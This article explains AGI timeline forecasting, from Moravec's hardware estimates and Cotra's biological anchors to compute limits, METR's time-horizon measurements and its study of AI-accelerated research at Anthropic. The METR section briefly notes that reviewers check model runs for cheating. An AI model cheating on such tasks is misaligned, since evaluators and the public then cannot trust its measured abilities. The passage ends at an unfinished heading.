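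So Moravec's dates were 2010 for an expensive machine and the 2020s for a cheap one. He is partly responsible for the confusion, because he introduced his list as a history of when he expected human-level robotic intelligence, then gave only dates for hardware. The 1998 paper gives a separate date for ability. It compares human skills to a landscape that computers are slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and movement and social interaction on the peaks. Moravec expected the water to cover the peaks "within another half century", or by about 2048.

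The table also shows that Moravec's estimate of the necessary computation rose tenfold between the 1980s and the 1990s. By luck, the date hardly moved, because computers had been getting cheaper faster than he expected.

### The hardware forecast against today's prices

Moravec was right about the hardware. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that AI chips sold at the end of 2025 delivered an average of 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second for each dollar. Dividing by 16, the number of bits in a common number format for AI, gives about 9 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for $1,000. At that rate, Moravec's 10¹⁴ would cost about $1,100. Since $1,000 in 1998 was worth nearly $2,000 in 2025, computation had reached his price after adjusting for inflation.

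The 10¹⁴ target is much less certain. The most thorough study of it is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He gave little weight to estimates from the retina and relied more on estimates of the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance. Based on these, he found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, and less than 10% likely that the task required more than 10²¹.

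The table applies Epoch AI's average price to each figure.

| Estimate of the computation needed | FLOP/s | Cost of the chips at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, bottom of the plausible range | 10¹³ | $110 |
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | $1,100 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | $11,000 |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | $110,000 |
| Carlsmith, top of the plausible range | 10¹⁷ | $1.1 million |
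| Carlsmith, over 90% likely to be enough | 10²¹ | $11 billion |

Kurzweil's price forecast was therefore too optimistic by a factor of about 100. Epoch AI found that computing performance per dollar has doubled about every 1.7 years since 2023. If that rate continued, 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would cost $1,000 in the second half of the 2030s, more than fifteen years later than Kurzweil forecast.

These comparisons make the forecasts look somewhat more accurate than they are. The prices cover chips but not the servers around them, and the speeds are theoretical peaks. The chips are also specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, whereas Moravec's curve was for general-purpose computers. Memory is a bigger problem. Moravec thought a machine would need about 100 million megabytes of memory to match the brain. Even at $2 a gigabyte, that much working memory would cost $200,000.

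Moravec was also wrong to suspect that progress might accelerate further. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, but had been falling more slowly since the mid-2010s. His forecast still held because its ten-year range left some room for a slowdown.

### Whether ability followed hardware

A cheap enough computer matters only if somebody can make it intelligent. Moravec argued that AI improves about as fast as researchers' computers do, and he used this to explain why the field had disappointed people for so long. Between 1960 and 1990, the computing power that a given sum could buy grew about 100,000-fold, but the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS because funding per researcher had fallen as fast as prices. A laboratory that had used a $10 million machine in the 1960s was using $10,000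 workstations by the late 1980s.

After 1990, computer prices kept falling but budgets had little further to fall, so AI researchers finally got more power, about 500 MIPS by 1998. Programs began to read print and recognise speech, and vehicles steered themselves across the country. Moravec saw chess as the exception to the long stall. Computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity, so chess programs kept getting faster and went from very poor play in the 1950s to beating the world champion in 1997.

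This is decent evidence that a shortage of computing power can hold AI back, but weaker evidence that more power is enough. Speed helps more directly in chess than in most problems, because a faster machine can look further ahead with much the same program. Moravec himself said the programmers also needed "a handful of good ideas", found by trial and error.

What happened once the hardware was affordable is a better test of the forecast. Grace (2015), a researcher at AI Impacts, argued that Moravec's price threshold of $1,000 was too low. A machine that could replace a worker paid $50 an hour and lasted three years would be worth about $1 million, so someone should want to build it long before its cost fell to $1,000. By her calculation, a computer with the power Moravec attributed to the brain cost only about $3 an hour to run in 2015. If his estimate of the brain was right, and if hardware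 mattered much more than software, robots should have been doing human jobs by then.

They weren't. Hardware reached Moravec's threshold without producing human-level AI, so at least one of those assumptions was wrong. Software may have been the missing part, or the brain may need more computation than he thought.

Moravec's date for fully intelligent machines has held up better than this failure might suggest. Many AI researchers in 1998 thought such machines were centuries away. By 2026, prominent people in the industry were saying that AGI had arrived, and many others expected it well before 2048. Even the expert panel's median estimate of 2050 was close to his date. But even if his timing is roughly right, he may still be wrong about the cause, since today's leading systems were developed in enormous data centres and did not depend on how powerful a $1,000 machine had become.

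### How far ahead a trend can be trusted

Moravec extended a price trend by three decades. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond developed a way to estimate how wrong such forecasts usually are. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift. If *y* is the logarithm of the cost in year *t*, then:

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + μ + *n*(*t*)

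Here μ is the drift, the average change per year, and *n* is a random shock. Shocks are permanent in this model, so if costs fall unusually slowly one year, the next year's change starts from the new level, with no tendency to return to the old trend line.

Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift from *m* past yearly changes and looks τ years ahead. The average squared error will be about:

*K*² × (τ + τ²/*m*)

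*K* is the typical size of a yearly shock. A further correction matters only when *m* is small. The term τ comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The term τ²/*m* comes from misjudging the drift, an error that recurs in every year of the forecast. This second term grows faster, so over long periods even a slight misjudgment of the drift becomes the main source of error.

Transistors, for example, have a drift of −0.50 and typical shocks of 0.24, based on 37 yearly changes. Over twenty years, their cost is expected to fall by a factor of about 22,000. The typical error is 0.24 × √(20 + 400/37), or about 1.33 on the logarithmic scale, so the true cost could easily be 3.8 times higher or lower. Over thirty years, roughly Moravec's horizon, this error factor grows to 5.9.

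In practice the errors are larger, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond's adjustment for this raises the thirty-year factor to about 11. That is still only about five years of progress at the transistor's usual rate, so Moravec's ten-year window was about as narrow as the evidence justified.

Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies, from polystyrene to DNA sequencing. For many past dates, they used only the previous six years of data to forecast costs up to twenty years ahead. Across more than 6,000 forecasts, the errors grew with time much as the model predicted. At the longest horizons, progress tended to be a little slower than forecast.

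That is impressive, but the test left out some of the worst cases. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period. A forecaster at the start would not have known which to drop. One of the 13 was nuclear power. The cost of nuclear electricity in the United States doubled or tripled after the first commercial plants opened in the 1950s, and for decades experts' cost forecasts were too low by a factor of about three. The price of solar modules, which came into use at about the same time, fell by a factor of about 2,330.

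A trend can also stop before it reaches a physical limit. Airliners became much faster until the late 1950s, but today's fly no faster than the Boeing 707 did in 1958. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but too few passengers would pay for the extra speed. Progress in computing depends on demand as well as engineering, and companies have so far been willing to pay for faster chips.

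Technology may get cheaper because of growing production rather than the passage of time. An older rule, Wright's law, says that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, as manufacturers learn from experience. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares this rule with the assumption that costs fall at a steady rate over time, and finds that the two forecasts usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts. The historical record is therefore little help in choosing between them. But if production experience is what lowers costs, computation will keep getting cheaper at the old rate only while production keeps growing at the old rate.

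### The rising cost of each doubling

A trend can look steady even as it takes more and more effort to maintain. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They estimate that research productivity in the semiconductor industry falls by about 6.8% a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). At that rate it halves every ten years, so the industry has to double its research effort every decade to keep Moore's law going.

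Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on the research, objects that it is unsurprising that later doublings of chip density take more people. After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as at the start, so the next doubling adds about 32 million times as much density as the first did.

This is a fair objection to the claim that ideas have become "harder to find", since that claim depends on what counts as one idea. The objection does not help the argument from trends, which requires the doublings to continue, however large they are. If each doubling takes more researchers than the last, Moore's law will last only as long as companies can find and pay them. The argument from trends therefore depends partly on the argument from investment, and a fall in spending would weaken both.

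### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a similar argument about intelligence in a 2011 essay against Kurzweil. They said that faster hardware would not be enough without software to match, and that writing it would require a deep scientific understanding of human thought. They argued that such understanding doesn't grow exponentially, because the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further and the more complicated their theories become. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake".

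Kurzweil replied that software had improved exponentially too. Computers solved one benchmark problem in production planning 43 million times as fast in 2003 as in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms accounted for the remaining factor of 43,000. He also argued that the brain's design can't be as complicated as Allen and Greaves feared, because it has to fit in the genome. He estimated that the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, roughly half of which concern the brain.

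The benchmark shows that algorithms can improve very quickly on a well-defined problem, but intelligence isn't one. The size of the genome does limit how long the brain's initial design can be. However, a short design can still be very hard to find, and the genome does not contain what a person learns after birth.

A bigger problem for Allen and Greaves's argument is that neural networks learn from examples, so developers could build systems that write and reason without first understanding human thought. Moravec had expected something like this. He predicted that large computers "at the factory", perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one in each robot, would do the learning, and that manufacturers would then copy the results into cheap machines.

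Learning by example removes some of the scientific difficulty but requires additional computation, which Moravec's $1,000 does not include. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. A machine fast enough to run a humanlike mind could therefore be far too slow to train one in a reasonable time. Forecasting AGI from the price of computation also requires estimating the cost of training, as Ajeya Cotra tried to do in 2020.

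## Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast: how much computation AGI needs and when someone can afford it

In July 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft of *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020), which became the most influential AI forecast of the early 2020s. She tried to estimate when a company or government could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Moravec had looked instead for a machine that cost $1,000.

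Her method estimates how many FLOP it would take to train such a system with 2020 algorithms and projects how many FLOP the largest buyer will be able to afford each year.

### Six guesses at the computation needed

Nobody knew how much computation a transformative system would need, so Cotra took six guesses from biology, the "anchors" of her title. She put most weight on three that treat the system as a very large neural network. For these, the training computation is:

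Training FLOP = *F* × *H* × (*K* × *P*^α)

*F* is the computation the model performs in one subjective second, the time it takes to do as much work as a person does in a second. Cotra's central estimate for *F* was 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain. *P* is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. She expected about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses. The term in brackets is the number of rounds of practice the model needs, which grows with *P* at a rate fixed by the constants *K* and α.

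*H* is the "effective horizon", or how long the model must act before its performance can be measured. This is almost immediate for predicting the next word of a text but might take years for running a company. All else equal, lengthening the horizon from one second to one year multiplies the training computation by about 32 million. This is why Cotra's estimates for neural networks range from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP.

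Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. Short horizons seemed enough for much paid work, such as answering customers' calls or writing routine code. But natural selection may have tuned some human abilities over generations, and a model might need similarly slow feedback to acquire them.

| Anchor | Assumption | Training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Training takes as much computation as a brain performs in about 30 years | About 10²⁴ | 5% |
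| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback comes within seconds or minutes | From about 10³¹ | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback takes hours or days | Between the two | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback takes months or years | Up to about 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Genome | The model has about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | About 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all nervous systems have performed since they first evolved | About 10⁴¹ | 10% |

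The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the largest of these amounts is too small.

The lowest anchor, the lifetime figure, has already proved too low. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to *Slowdown After 2028*. That is some twenty times the lifetime figure, but GPT-4 was not transformative in Cotra's sense. She had expected this and gave the anchor little weight.

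### Scaling laws

The neural-network anchors assume that networks keep improving as they grow. The evidence for this comes from scaling laws. Researchers at OpenAI published influential ones for language models in 2020, and in 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a version that became standard:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

*L* is the model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. The 1.69 is error that training cannot remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP.

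DeepMind's model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives an error of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. With ten times the parameters and ten times the data, which takes a hundred times the compute, the error is about 1.81. The part that training can remove falls from 0.25 to 0.12. Halving the removable error therefore takes roughly a hundred times the compute, so developers have to increase compute exponentially to keep improving at a steady pace.

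Nothing in the formula marks the error at which a model becomes generally intelligent. Cotra needed the biological anchors to supply that missing point.

### From FLOP to a date

Three trends determine when someone can afford the training: the price of computation, progress in algorithms, and how much the largest buyer will spend. Here is a calculation for a requirement of 10³⁴ FLOP, near the middle of the neural-network range, using round numbers close to Cotra's assumptions:

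1. A dollar buys about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and this doubles every two and a half years. By 2043 a dollar buys about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.
2. The largest training budget reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest national economy. By 2043 it has hit the ceiling, at about $400 billion.
3. That budget buys about 2.4 × 10³¹ FLOP.
4. Better algorithms make each FLOP go 30% further every year, or about 420 times as far by 2043. The budget therefore achieves what 10³⁴ FLOP would have achieved in 2020.

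This anchor gives a date of 2043. Forecasters call the result of the fourth step "effective compute", the amount of computation adjusted for the quality of the algorithms.

If better algorithms triple what each FLOP can accomplish every year, with all other assumptions unchanged, the forecast date moves eleven years earlier, to 2032, and the training costs only about $11 billion.

Changing the computation requirement matters less than changing the growth rates. Lowering the requirement tenfold gives a date of 2040 and raising it tenfold gives 2047, so a hundredfold disagreement about how much computation intelligence takes shifts the date by about seven years. The growth rates deserved more of the attention that many of Cotra's critics gave to the anchors.

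Cotra combined all the anchors into one distribution. The blogger Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* summarises the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and an almost 80% chance by 2100.

### The rate that Cotra got wrong

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI. They found that the best network of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, a 2012 network, to reach the same accuracy, a halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers couldn't work on it as directly as they could on a narrow benchmark.

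The adjustment was sensible but went in the wrong direction. Alexander's follow-up, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), compares her assumptions with Epoch AI's later measurements. Her forecasts of spending and chip prices were fairly close, but algorithms improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% she assumed. Later research showed that measured progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. Researchers have already found most of the savings on easy tasks, which by 2019 included matching AlexNet.

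In 2022, Cotra moved her own median forecast to 2040. She had come to think that AI good enough to speed up AI research would be transformative by itself, and that training with short horizons might be enough to produce it.

In 2023 her colleague Tom Davidson extended the model to include AI that helps with its own development. In his report for Open Philanthropy, he estimated that going from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, this extension moved the median from 2053 to 2043, and John Crox's 2025 rerun of Davidson's model with Epoch AI's figures gave a date of about 2030.

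Faster growth accounts for only about half of that last change. Crox also judged that the AI of late 2024 could already automate a few per cent of AI research tasks, and therefore cut the effective compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to about 2 × 10³² FLOP. Others might reasonably dispute that judgement of what AI could do in 2024.

Other compute-based forecasts have also moved, and Sarma and colleagues found that the models' central estimates are now in the 2030s. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the models share a structure and use data from Epoch AI.

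### Where the growth in training compute comes from

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November) estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, and the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying these two rates gives 5.2-fold growth a year, which accounts for essentially all the growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, increased spending contributes about three quarters of it.

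The first premise of the argument from trends is about how much computation a given sum of money buys, but cheaper computation has supplied only about a quarter of the growth in training compute. Spending may also have accelerated. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found that training costs were growing 2.4-fold a year since 2016, though it covered a different period and set of models.

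A higher training bill can mean more chips or a longer run. In a separate analysis of leading models since 2018, Epoch AI split the growth by physical cause:

| Cause | Growth per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69-fold | About 40% |
| Longer training | 1.53-fold | About 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | About 27% |

Training runs can't keep getting longer for many more years. Chips and algorithms improve so quickly that a developer planning a very long run would do better to start later with better ones. Epoch AI estimates that the longest worthwhile run is about nine months, a length leading systems will reach around 2027 if current trends continue. If training time then stopped growing and nothing else grew faster to compensate, annual growth in training computation would fall from about 4.2-fold to about 2.7-fold.

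### Whether the brain is any guide

Yudkowsky published the best-known attack on Cotra's method, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, in December 2021. His main objection was that the computation a task needs depends on the method. He argued that engineers will not build intelligence the way evolution did, so a forecaster can infer almost nothing from the brain's computation about how much a different design would use. He also thought researchers would probably find better methods well before 2050, and that a steady rate of "algorithmic progress" can't represent such discoveries.

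He supported this with the record of earlier forecasts, including Moravec's. In *Bio Anchors*, Scott Alexander paraphrases both sides of the debate. Yudkowsky expects that two years before the end of the world, someone will still be publishing a biological estimate that puts AGI thirty years away. Open Philanthropy's side replies that Cotra's method would have pointed to around 2050 even if someone had applied it years earlier, so the forecast date does not keep moving later.

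Since then, the forecast date has moved closer, contrary to the jibe that AGI is always thirty years away. Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was probably too late, but AI has improved largely in the way Cotra modelled, through bigger networks, more compute and steadily better algorithms. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* points out that his argument allowed for this. He thought AGI would come before 2050 either because existing methods would work sooner than Cotra expected or because someone would find new ones, and so far the first looks more likely.

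Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, defends the method in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He accepts most of the specific criticisms but thinks the estimates are still useful for ruling out extreme views. For example, the evolution anchor allows for an extremely wasteful search, so anyone confident that AGI won't come even when developers can afford that much computation needs to explain what engineers would still be missing.

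This defence works for the upper bound, as long as computing keeps improving long enough to reach it. A blogger who writes as Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's model was mostly an assumption that Moore's law would continue. The defence is weaker for the lower bound. Cotra's distribution gave only about a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, while many forecasters now put it at roughly 50%. Her figure was low partly because she entered a single value for the rate of algorithmic progress instead of a range. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had criticised the model for this overconfidence years before the rerun.

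### Ten steps multiplied together

Cotra's approach asks when enough computation will be available. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who works on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, asked what else would have to go right. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, entered their answer in a contest that Open Philanthropy ran. They gave each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps had succeeded:

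| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in quantity | 60% |
| Industry massively expands chip and power production | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
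| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Depressions do not derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The target is very demanding, because AI has to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and be widely used. AGI that could do every office job at great expense would not count.

Multiplying ten probabilities almost always produces a small number. Even if each step had a 93% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed would be only about 50%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge this and say they avoided the usual mistakes of ignoring alternative routes and forgetting that success at one step makes the others more likely. For instance, they assumed that chip factories would be built much faster in a world on its way to AGI.

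The last five steps have little effect on the result. Even if war, regulation and the other disruptions were impossible, the probability would be only about 1%. The third step matters most, and it depends on an estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s. That is about 100,000 to a million times Cotra's central figure and well above the range that Carlsmith found plausible. Raising the probability of this step from 16% to 80% would raise the overall probability to 2%.

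The steps may be less separate than they look in the table. If AI could do the work of chip designers and robotics engineers, it would help with the robots, the running costs and the factories all at once. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that it would speed up hardware much, because chips are already close to some physical limits. Davidson, in his model, assumes that this kind of help becomes large. So the disagreement is mostly about whether AI will accelerate its own development, and the multiplication can't settle that. It is most useful as a reminder that cheap, universal automation requires much more than a trained model.

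### Power, chips, data and money

All the compute-based forecasts assume that growth continues for long enough. In 2024, Epoch AI examined the physical limits and concluded that developers could probably do training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, as far beyond the models of 2024 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2. Electric power would probably be the first constraint, followed by the capacity to manufacture chips. At a larger scale, the time signals take to pass between and within chips would cap runs somewhere between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP with 2024 equipment.

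The supply of human writing is also finite, and *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that it will become a constraint around the end of the decade. Developers partly get around this limit by having models attempt problems whose answers a computer can check, then training them on the successful attempts. This works well for mathematics and programming, but less well when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good.

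By 2026, money looked like a tighter limit than it had in 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for the world, and it can keep growing faster than the world only by taking a larger share of the total. If the two companies start with 20% and both keep up that pace, they will use about 80% within five years.

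After that, leading developers could expand only as fast as the industry builds. To sustain fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from about $1 trillion. Even if spending only doubled each year from 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, about 7 or 8% of the world's current output. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

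The figures from late 2026 are consistent with this. Chipmakers' quarterly sales of new AI computing capacity are growing about 2.5-fold a year, half the long-run rate for training compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's spending on compute is still growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, so the leading companies' share of computing capacity is still rising. Power supply has not stopped them so far, and OpenAI's data-centre capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, to 1.9 gigawatts. But a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so it is hard to speed up expansion at short notice.

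The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 400 times larger. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, a developer would reach that size in early 2029. If they grow 2.5-fold a year, it would happen around 2032. The 2024 estimate therefore still looks achievable, but only if the largest runs keep growing faster than the supply of chips.

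In 2025, Benjamin Todd used these limits to argue that researchers are most likely to reach AGI while compute and the research workforce are growing fastest, and that neither can keep growing at its current rate much beyond 2030. He concluded that either AGI arrives by about then, or progress slows and the chance of reaching it in any given year falls. He thought the two outcomes about equally likely, though he said his estimate for AGI by 2030 ranged from 30% to 80% depending on the day.

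The limits support the claim that growth will slow without some economic transformation, and the 2026 evidence has strengthened that claim. But "AGI by 2030 or slower progress" would be just as true if AGI by 2030 had a 5% chance, so the limits don't justify giving it even odds. The odds have to come from a judgement about how close current systems are to AGI. A slowdown would also be gradual, since companies that spent the same amount every year would still add chips, and the chips would keep improving.

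Todd's reasoning weakens some popular positions, such as expecting AGI in 2045 because "the trend will continue". The trend probably can't last that long. The main way to avoid the limits would be for AI to do enough of the research to keep algorithms improving without ever larger budgets. Compute figures alone can't show whether that has started, which is one reason forecasters in 2025 and 2026 turned to measuring the work AI systems could do.

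## Forecasts of 2025 and 2026 from what AI systems can do

Moravec and Cotra had to guess how much computation general intelligence takes. Forecasters can avoid this guess by measuring what AI systems can do and how quickly that is improving. They still need a scale of ability with no maximum, and a point on it that corresponds to AGI or to some milestone on the way.

Ordinary tests don't measure AI progress well. AI systems soon get nearly everything right on a given test, and their scores on the harder test that replaces it aren't comparable with the old ones, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. In March 2025 METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, proposed comparing tasks by how long they take a skilled person.

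### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the measurement:

1. METR collects over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a computer can score the result. In one of the longer tasks, which Understanding AI describes, a programmer needs about eight hours to make a program for testing trading strategies run faster on graphics chips.
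2. Professionals with about five years' experience on average do the tasks as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times.
3. The model attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.

The curve has this form:

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

*P* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time and *h* is the 50% time horizon. The constant *b* sets how steeply *P* falls as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The 80% horizon will matter more to an employer who needs reliable work. Those two points make *b* about 0.58, so the curve predicts that the model would succeed at 28% of tasks that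 take a person 24 hours.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model runs. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

GPT-2, a 2019 model, had a time horizon of about two seconds. GPT-5, from August 2025, reached about two hours and 17 minutes. METR originally found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (3.3-fold growth a year). According to METR's *Featured Research*, nine other benchmarks, in fields such as mathematics, robotics and self-driving, showed broadly similar rates of improvement. The trend is therefore probably not specific to METR's own tasks. However, the horizons differ greatly between fields, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all valuable work.

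### Faster doubling and a scale that ran out

In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated the analysis with more tasks. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 was still 196 days, but since 2023 it was 131 days, or almost sevenfold growth a year. The old tasks had given 165 days for the period since 2023, so some of the apparent acceleration came from changing the test.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of four measures, mostly of programming and mathematics.

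By May 2026, METR's tasks were too short to measure the best models reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to its results, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November and added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the result as continued exponential growth in some abilities, with weaker performance on tasks that need judgement.

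Using this trend to predict when AGI will arrive requires choosing a threshold, and nobody knows the right one. If the horizon was 16 hours in May 2026 and AGI requires a horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, the horizon must double about seven more times. That would take until late 2028 at 131 days per doubling, or until early 2030 at 196 days. If AGI requires ten working years, the dates become early 2030 and late 2031. AGI might also require skills that programming tasks of any length don't measure.

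### METR's study of Anthropic

Time-horizon measurements cover public models, while companies keep stronger ones for their own use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the first detailed outside study of whether AI is speeding up AI research inside a leading company.

METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to a summary quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, their data included test scores for unreleased models, training compute, records of algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

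The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR's researchers think Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

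METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, although a larger model had been an obvious explanation. In the spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that Anthropic might have brought future gains forward by making Mythos about five times as large as its predecessor, a jump it could not keep repeating. Todd thought this more plausible than AI making the researchers three times as fast.

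METR now attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the estimate as about 80%, with high uncertainty. METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. People still direct most of the research. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that by August, Claude models could do most of the task from a brief instruction in 26% of the research and development work Anthropic measured, up from under 1% in February. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area.

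The 80% figure is the least well supported in the study. Epoch AI found that growth in its index had already accelerated by 90% in April 2024, around the time developers began training models to reason at length before they answer. AI was doing little AI research then, so progress can nearly double in speed for other reasons. Only evidence from inside the company can show that automation is the cause this time.

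Most of that evidence is secret. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends this on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR acknowledges that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

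There are some reasons for that trust. METR takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models, and it published a conclusion unfavorable to Anthropic, its host. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's researchers agree that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but think the company had plausibly already crossed its own early-warning threshold for automated research.

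METR lists reasons its estimate could be too high or too low. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast by comparison. But some growth rates had recently risen again. METR saw nothing that would clearly stop further acceleration over the next twelve months, though its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

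### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

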